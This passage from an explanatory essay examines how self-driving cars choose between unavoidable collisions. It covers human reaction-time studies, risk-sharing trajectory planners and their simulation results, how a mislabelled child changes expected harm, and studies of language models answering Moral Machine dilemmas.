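Real drivers usually have no warning. In a 2000 review, the psychologist Marc Green estimated that drivers typically take about 0.7 seconds to start braking when they expect to brake, and about 1.5 seconds when something enters the road unexpectedly. In a 1986 experiment, Paul Olson and Michael Sivak placed a piece of foam rubber in the lane just beyond the crest of a hill. The 64 drivers did not know it was there, and 95% responded within about 1.6 seconds.

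At 30 mph a car covers about 20 m in 1.5 seconds. By the earlier calculation, it then needs 12.8 m to stop, or 7.9 m to steer around a child directly ahead. A driver therefore has a real choice between braking and steering only if the child appears between about 28 and 33 m away. If she is closer, the driver can't avoid her, and if she is farther away, braking is enough. Even this range is generous, because it assumes the driver uses all the tyres' grip, which few people do.

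Within that range, the driver would have about a second and a half to notice what stands beside the road, compare it with the child and steer accurately. Sütfeld's participants had one second, but they were expecting the obstacles and only had to press a key. They still hit the only obstacle in 12% of the trials where the other lane was empty.

Most drivers seem to brake in an emergency. In 1994 Lisa Adams, at the University of Michigan, reviewed the research on emergency manoeuvres and concluded that drivers are more likely to brake than to steer, even when steering would work better. Braking is a habit from ordinary driving, while few people have ever practised a hard swerve. Crash records suggest that many drivers brake late or not at all. In the German reconstructions described earlier, the cars slowed by only about 4 km/h in the last two seconds, which firm braking would do in about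 a sixth of a second. However, these records leave out drivers who braked in time to avoid hitting someone.

There is little evidence that drivers in an emergency choose what to hit. The Uber operator who steered away from an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car may have made such a choice, or may equally have steered away from the danger and only then seen the parked car. It is hard to tell which from a crash report. To find out, researchers would need to record where drivers looked before they turned the wheel, in a simulator where the drivers did not expect a crash and could both brake and steer. In most experiments on moral choice, participants are warned, and most experiments on reaction time include only one thing to hit.

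### Three different human-like targets

The studies of opinion and behaviour lead to different specifications for a car, and the law to yet another.

| Collision | What people say the car should do | What a driver would probably do | What the law expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child ahead, tree to one side | Hit the tree | Brake late and stay in the lane | In Germany, hit the tree unless that endangers another life |
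| Child ahead, 80-year-old to one side | Save the child or stay in the lane, depending on the question | Brake late and stay in the lane | In Germany and the EU, ignore age |
| One passenger or ten pedestrians | Sacrifice the passenger, but not in their own car | Brake late and stay in the lane | In the EU, do not rank the pedestrians below the passenger |

The middle column is an inference from reaction times and the preference for braking, since nobody has tested surprised drivers on these particular choices. If the inference is right, a car that copied drivers would often hit the child in the first row, although almost no driver would say afterwards that this was the better outcome. It would also copy their 1.5-second delay, which no developer should want. Waymo's NIEON model makes much better use of human reactions, as a benchmark for the software to beat.

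Only the broadest preferences people state are reliable enough to use in a car's planner. People say they would spare humans over animals and objects, and more lives over fewer, at least if the car knows how many people there are. Many also prefer to spare children, but the strength of that preference depends on the question and varies between countries, and German and EU law forbid a car to act on it in an unavoidable collision.

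The surveys don't cover how fast the car should have been going, because every scenario begins when the crash is already close. Experiments on reaction times start just as late. Only the legal standard applies to the minutes before, so it is the most useful of the three targets for preventing injuries.

A developer can combine them by having the car follow the law during the approach, respond faster than a human driver in the emergency, and apply the coarse public ranking to any choice that remains. An end-to-end network trained on recordings of human driving learns the habits in the middle column, so its developers have to train it not to brake late.

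## Tests of software that chooses between collisions

Most people agree that a car should hit an object rather than a person, but a planner can't use that preference until someone turns it into numbers. Engineers usually do so with risk, the probability of an event multiplied by how bad it would be. For each path the car could take, a risk-based planner estimates everyone's chance of being in a collision, multiplies it by the harm that collision would do them, and adds up the results:

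risk of path *u* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*u*) × *H*ᵢ(*u*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that person *i* is in a collision if the car takes path *u*, and *H*ᵢ is the harm to that person, who may be a passenger. A planner that uses only this formula picks the path with the lowest total risk, no matter who bears it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) added rules for sharing the risk among people in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. They released their code, and most later work on the subject starts from their planner.

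### From candidate paths to a score

The planner samples many paths the car could physically follow. A neural network predicts each other road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of possible positions around it. The planner calculates the probability of a collision from how much that spread overlaps each of the car's possible paths.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

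Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions. If a 1,800 kg car travelling at 30 mph hits a 25 kg child who is standing still, the child's speed changes by 29.6 mph and the car's by 0.4 mph. A tree that doesn't move acts like a body of unlimited mass, so a car that hits one loses all 30 mph. The formula therefore puts nearly all the harm on the child in the first collision and on the passengers in the second.

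A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

*H* = 1 / (1 + exp(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. They left out property damage. They also left out age and sex, as German and EU law would require in an unavoidable collision.

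The planner then discards any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable value. For example, overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road might be too risky, so the car would stay behind. The planner chooses among the remaining paths based on risk, comfort and progress. If every path exceeds the maximum, as would happen in a forced-choice collision, it chooses among them based on risk alone.

### Four rules for sharing risk

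The risk score combines four terms, and the weights *w* set how much each one counts:

*J*_risk = *w*_B *J*_B + *w*_E *J*_E + *w*_M *J*_M − *w*_B *J*_R

(The paper prints *J*_B again at the end of this equation, but its text describes *J*_R.)

| Term | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes, *J*_B | Average of everyone's risk *R*ᵢ | Low risk overall |
| Equality, *J*_E | Average difference in risk between two people | Similar risk for everyone |
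| Maximin, *J*_M | (Largest possible harm)^*γ*, with *γ* ≥ 1 | A mild worst case, however unlikely |
| Responsibility, *J*_R | Σ *r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, with *r*ᵢ from 0 to just under 1 | Less protection for whoever created the danger |

Kirchmair and Paulo criticised this approach in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations.

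For example, suppose path A exposes each of two people to a risk of 1%, while path B exposes one to 0.9% and the other to 0.1%. With equal weights, and the same worst case on both paths, A scores 0.010 for average risk and 0 for inequality. B scores 0.005 for average risk and 0.008 for inequality, a total of 0.013. The planner picks A because its total is lower, even though B is safer for both people. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. An equality weight below 0.625 would make the planner choose B here, but the paper leaves the weights to future user studies and public agreement.

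Maximin is probably the clearest example of a principle used outside its original context. Geisslinger and colleagues take it from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to the basic institutions of a society, not to single manoeuvres. On the road, it makes the planner avoid the worst possible injury even if that injury is extremely unlikely. Raising the exponent *γ* weakens this effect, and the value chosen can determine whether the principle dominates the planner or hardly matters. A possible harm of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the score if *γ* is 1, far more than any ordinary risk, but only about 0.01 if *γ* is 20.

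The responsibility term is the most awkward one when a child runs into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues included it partly to discourage people who know self-driving cars will stop from stepping in front of them. The planner works out where each road user could legally and physically be. If a collision would happen outside that area, it can treat the road user as responsible and give their risk less weight. A seven-year-old who runs out from between parked cars may well be outside the area, and the planner doesn't take her age into account. By contrast, German civil law doesn't hold children under ten liable for accidents with motor vehicles unless they cause them on purpose.

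The printed formula also seems to contain a mistake, because it divides the Bayes term by the number of road users but doesn't do the same to the responsibility term. In a scene with ten road users, the Bayes term adds a tenth of the risk to someone with *r* = 0.2 to the score, and the responsibility term subtracts a fifth. On these two terms alone, the formula would favor endangering that person. The paper states that the planner never tries to endanger someone without some benefit, so the released code may well differ.

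Kirchmair and Paulo have since written a book about moral dilemmas and self-driving cars. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, they argue that the public has to decide whom the cars save and whom they kill. Geisslinger and colleagues also want public agreement, but on weights and a risk limit. Those settings would also affect who gets hurt, but very few voters could explain what an equality weight of 0.625 would do.

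### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenes come from recordings of real roads, and engineers built others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They set all the weights equal and turned off the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

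Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the risks to the planner's own car were only slightly higher. This was partly to be expected, because the researchers scored the planners with the same risk model that the ethical planner uses to minimise risk. The collisions that occurred in the simulations are a more independent check, and they showed a smaller advantage for the ethical planner. Total harm to other road users was similar with both planners, though there were few collisions to compare.

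The simulations also gave the planner the exact type and position of every object. The only uncertainty was about where other road users would go next, so the tests included no recognition errors, such as a child labeled "tree". TUM (2023), the researchers' university in Munich, announced plans to test the planner on roads with its research vehicle, EDGAR, but at that point the planner had run only in simulation.

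Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. A self-driving car might overtake through another driver's blind spot and pull in ahead. Its software has the car's planned path and may rate the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver doesn't know that path and could brake or swerve. The harm can also differ between the two vehicles, as when a car collides with a lorry.

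Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each possible collision, one from the car's side and one from the other road user's. The second also depends on how predictable the car's plan is to that person. The planner minimises the first risk in its egoistic setting, the second in its altruistic setting, and the average of the two in its collective setting. The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios at a T-junction, a merge and a highway with each of the three settings. They also used three levels of uncertainty about the car's plan where the level made a difference.

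Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting lowered the risk score of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3% and raised the car's own by 7.5 to 8.7%. These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be subtracted from each other, but the collective setting's combined score was no higher than the egoistic setting's in any comparison. Complete altruism did worst overall because it added a lot of risk for the car and barely helped anyone else more than the collective setting did.

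In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it. At a merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if other drivers could easily predict its plan, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap behind. This is sensible driving, but the simulated drivers never reacted to the car. The researchers also set those drivers' uncertainty by hand, because hardly any models estimate it.

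Neither team reports separately what its planner did when it could no longer avoid hitting one of two things. In an earlier paper from 2021, Geisslinger and other colleagues noted that, unlike a trolley, a planner has no initial setting because it actively computes all its paths. People in the surveys of uncertain outcomes regarded staying in the lane as a reasonable default, but such a planner has no built-in preference for it, so developers who want that default have to add it.

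### When the tree may be a child

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A car can no longer stop, and its two remaining paths end at a parked van and at an object that the perception system has labelled "tree". The risk of a serious injury to anyone is 0.02 if the car hits a tree, 0.025 if it hits the van and 0.30 if it hits a child. If *q* is the chance that the "tree" is really a child, the expected harm of steering towards it is

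(1 − *q*) × 0.02 + *q* × 0.30 = 0.02 + 0.28*q*

| Chance that the "tree" is a child | Expected harm, "tree" | Expected harm, van | Better target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | 0.0250 | "Tree" |
| 1% | 0.0228 | 0.0250 | "Tree" |
| 1.8% | 0.0250 | 0.0250 | Equal |
| 3% | 0.0284 | 0.0250 | Van |
| 5% | 0.0340 | 0.0250 | Van |

The choice reverses when the probability that the object is a child reaches about 1.8%. Even if the perception system assigns a 97% probability to a tree, the car should hit the van if the remaining 3% is for a child.

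The break-even point is the extra harm of the alternative divided by the extra harm of hitting a child:

*q** = (*H*_van − *H*_tree) / (*H*_child − *H*_tree)

If the risk of hitting the van were 0.05, the maximum acceptable chance that the tree was actually a child would be 10.7%. If that risk were 0.021, the maximum would be 0.36%. No fixed confidence threshold is right for every collision, so the planner needs the probability as well as the most likely label.

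That number also has to be accurate when it is very small. Engineers commonly check calibration by sorting detections into bands of confidence, perhaps ten percentage points wide, and averaging the errors. A detector that reports a 1% chance of a child when the true rate is 3% is off by two points, which would be an excellent result on such a check, but in the example that error would send the car into the wrong target.

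Low probabilities are also easy to shift without anyone noticing. A common way to recalibrate a network is to divide all its raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For the child in the cardboard robot costume, the raw scores gave "post" 91% and "pedestrian" 5%. Dividing the scores by 2 raises "pedestrian" to 15%, and multiplying them by 2 lowers it to 0.2%. "Post" remains the most likely label in all three versions, so the detector's accuracy doesn't change, but multiplying the scores by 2 moves the probability of "pedestrian" from above 1.8% to below it.

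Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. If 1% of the objects with a certain score are children, engineers need to examine about 800 of them to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.8%. Those objects should also resemble those a car encounters in an emergency, such as half-hidden shapes in bad light.

Galloway found that the harm estimates also have errors, and these can easily exceed the half-point difference between the tree and the van. A real planner would do better to treat the two as equal and aim for whichever was less likely to be a person.

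### Passing doubt about the label to the planner

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of passing the perception system's uncertainty about an object's label to the software downstream. It compared two programs that predict other road users' movements. Trajectron++ uses each object's past positions and speeds. HAICU is built on the same network but also receives the probability of every possible label at each moment. Unlike Uber's software in Tempe, HAICU would keep an object's movement history when its label changed, and would use the changing label as further information.

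Both programs fed the same planner, which keeps the car away from where another vehicle may be. The planner draws an ellipse that should contain the vehicle's future position with a chosen probability, then enlarges it by the size of the two vehicles. The ellipses block the road if the predicted spread is too wide, and the car risks a collision if the spread is too narrow or in the wrong place.

The researchers trained HAICU and Trajectron++ on a dataset that includes label probabilities. On that dataset, HAICU's best predictions over three seconds were off by 0.63 m on average, compared with 0.72 m for Trajectron++. The researchers then tested the complete software in nuPlan, a simulator in which other vehicles respond to the car's actions. Their baseline was a simple rule that everyone keeps their current speed and direction.

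| Measure in nuPlan | Trajectron++ | HAICU | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, planning 3 s ahead | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Driving score, planning 8 s ahead | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Calibration error, 3 s | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Calibration error, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU drove much better than Trajectron++ when planning eight seconds ahead. At three seconds, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, since the standard errors were 0.04 to 0.05. HAICU's lead over the constant-speed rule could also be due to chance at both three and eight seconds.

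Shah and colleagues conclude that passing uncertainty downstream helps, but nuPlan doesn't provide label probabilities, so HAICU ran without the one input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. Its better score therefore can't come from information that an object might be a child. At most, training with label probabilities had improved its predictions in general.

It is also unclear whether better calibration improved the driving. By the usual measure, HAICU's calibration error in nuPlan was no lower than the competing method's. The researchers rely instead on negative log-likelihood, which takes into account both how precise and how accurate predictions are, and on which HAICU did better. They also directly changed the spread of HAICU's predictions about where a vehicle will go. The driving score was 0.73 with the original spread, 0.77 with a third of the variance, and 0.64 with five times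 the variance. The size of the spread therefore seems to affect how well the car drives. But the child-or-tree example depends on the probability of a label, which the driving test didn't vary.

In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) describe software that passes three other kinds of uncertainty to its planner, about what a driver intends, which path they will follow and where the car is. At a simulated junction without signals, the software had no collisions, compared with collision rates of 36% for a planner that ignored uncertainty and 10% for a standard one that allowed for it. They also ran it on small wheeled robots. The software doesn't pass on uncertainty about what an object is, and it plans around only the most likely intention, although it is more cautious when intentions are almost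 equally likely. A planner that treated object labels in this way would ignore a 3% chance that an object was a child.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about what an object is from uncertainty about where it is. The software it describes builds several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path for each and estimates how much better the car would do if the true version were known. It sends a request to a slower, more capable vision-language model in a data centre only if the estimated gain is large enough. In the CARLA driving simulator, this halved unnecessary requests compared with sending them at fixed intervals, and raised the share of successful journeys by more than 6%.

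This method gives a sensible answer for the tree and the van. At a 3% chance of a child, knowing for certain what the object is would lower the expected harm from 0.0250 to about 0.0202. At a 0.1% chance, the reduction would be about 18 times smaller. But a car at 30 mph travels 6.7 m while it waits half a second for a reply, which is longer than the stretch of road where it can no longer stop but could still steer around a child. The car therefore has to check before the emergency, while it is still unsure what the roadside object is. Chen and colleagues tested their method on avoiding unknown obstacles, not on choosing between collisions.

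### Language models on Moral Machine scenarios

Some driving software now uses language models to interpret unusual scenes, and researchers have tested such models on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2024), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 text descriptions of the dilemmas. The models broadly agreed with users of the Moral Machine website that a car should spare humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from the users on some other factors. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than the users'.

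Some of that difference may come from comparing each model with a group of people. When three in four users spare the young, the figure mostly reflects disagreement between people. A language model is more like a single respondent, and one person who cares about age might also spare the young nearly every time. A fairer test would compare the models with individuals who each answer many questions.

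Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) extended the experiment to 52 models in *Large-Scale Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. Answers from commercial models, and from open models with more than 10 billion parameters, were relatively close to human answers, and larger open models were closer than smaller ones. Newer versions of a model weren't consistently closer than older ones, and many models gave too much weight to particular principles. A routine software update could therefore change whom a carmaker's cars would choose to hit.

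In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) put such dilemmas to 19 models in more than 100 languages. They compared the answers with the preferences of Moral Machine users from countries where people speak those languages, and found that the match varied considerably from one language to another.

Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. In *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg found that models could change their answers when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences did not hold up. This is a serious problem for such research, because an answer that changes with the option's label is poor evidence of a moral preference. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive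 Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and that some tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Such a model could answer "no" to both "Should the car swerve?" and "Should the car stay in its lane?"

All these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. A better model wouldn't remove the other limitation, which is that the prompts already identify the objects, such as a girl in one lane and a tree in the other. In a car, the perception system would have to identify them. The answers show which values a model expresses in text, but a model that always chooses to spare the girl might still fail to recognize her in a photograph.

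Pictures would make the test more realistic but not necessarily a test of driving. *M³oralBench* (2024), for example, asks vision-language models to judge everyday moral situations illustrated with computer-generated images. Its images are meant to convey the story clearly, whereas a road scene may show a child as a hundred blurred pixels. A useful driving version would also need the no-picture control that Xie and colleagues used.

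### Testing the whole chain

Apparently nobody has published a test that starts with raw sensor data and ends with a choice between two unavoidable collisions. The image tests end once the software has labelled what it sees, and the track tests measure braking towards a single dummy. The planner tests start with perfect labels, and the language-model tests don't involve a car.

Existing tools make such a test feasible. A simulator like CARLA can generate camera and lidar data for a scene in which a child and a tree stand in the only two paths left. Engineers would run the complete software on that data, record every path the planner considered, and then repeat the run with the correct labels given to the planner. If the car hits the child only in the first run, the software failed to recognise her. If it hits her in both, the fault lies in the harm weights or in the planner. Swapping the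 child and the tree would reveal a simple preference for one side. If the car chose correctly in all of 300 independent runs, the rule of three would put its error rate below 1% for scenes of that kind. However, simulated images are easier to recognise than some real ones.

An end-to-end network may have no place to insert a correct label, which would make the second run impossible. Engineers could still vary the scene, for instance by making the child easier for the camera to see, and check whether the choice changes.

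Companies may run tests like these privately. In the safety reports they had published by 2020, they emphasised traffic rules and avoiding collisions. Some alluded to extreme situations, but none discussed trolley-like dilemmas directly. The companies' most specific public statements date from 2016, when Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that the company's cars would save the people inside them. After an outcry, the company said that neither programmers nor automated systems had the right to weigh human lives. The same year, Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said that its cars had never had to make such a choice and that the answer was almost always to brake hard.

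Chris Urmson, who led that project before it became Waymo, had said more precisely in 2015 that the cars would try hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles on the road, and then things that don't move. Waymo's damage score for objects suggests that in 2024 its software still ranked the things a car might hit. Under Urmson's order, the car would hit the tree rather than the child. But if the car applies the order using only each object's most likely label, it will put a child it has mistaken for a tree in the last group instead of the first.
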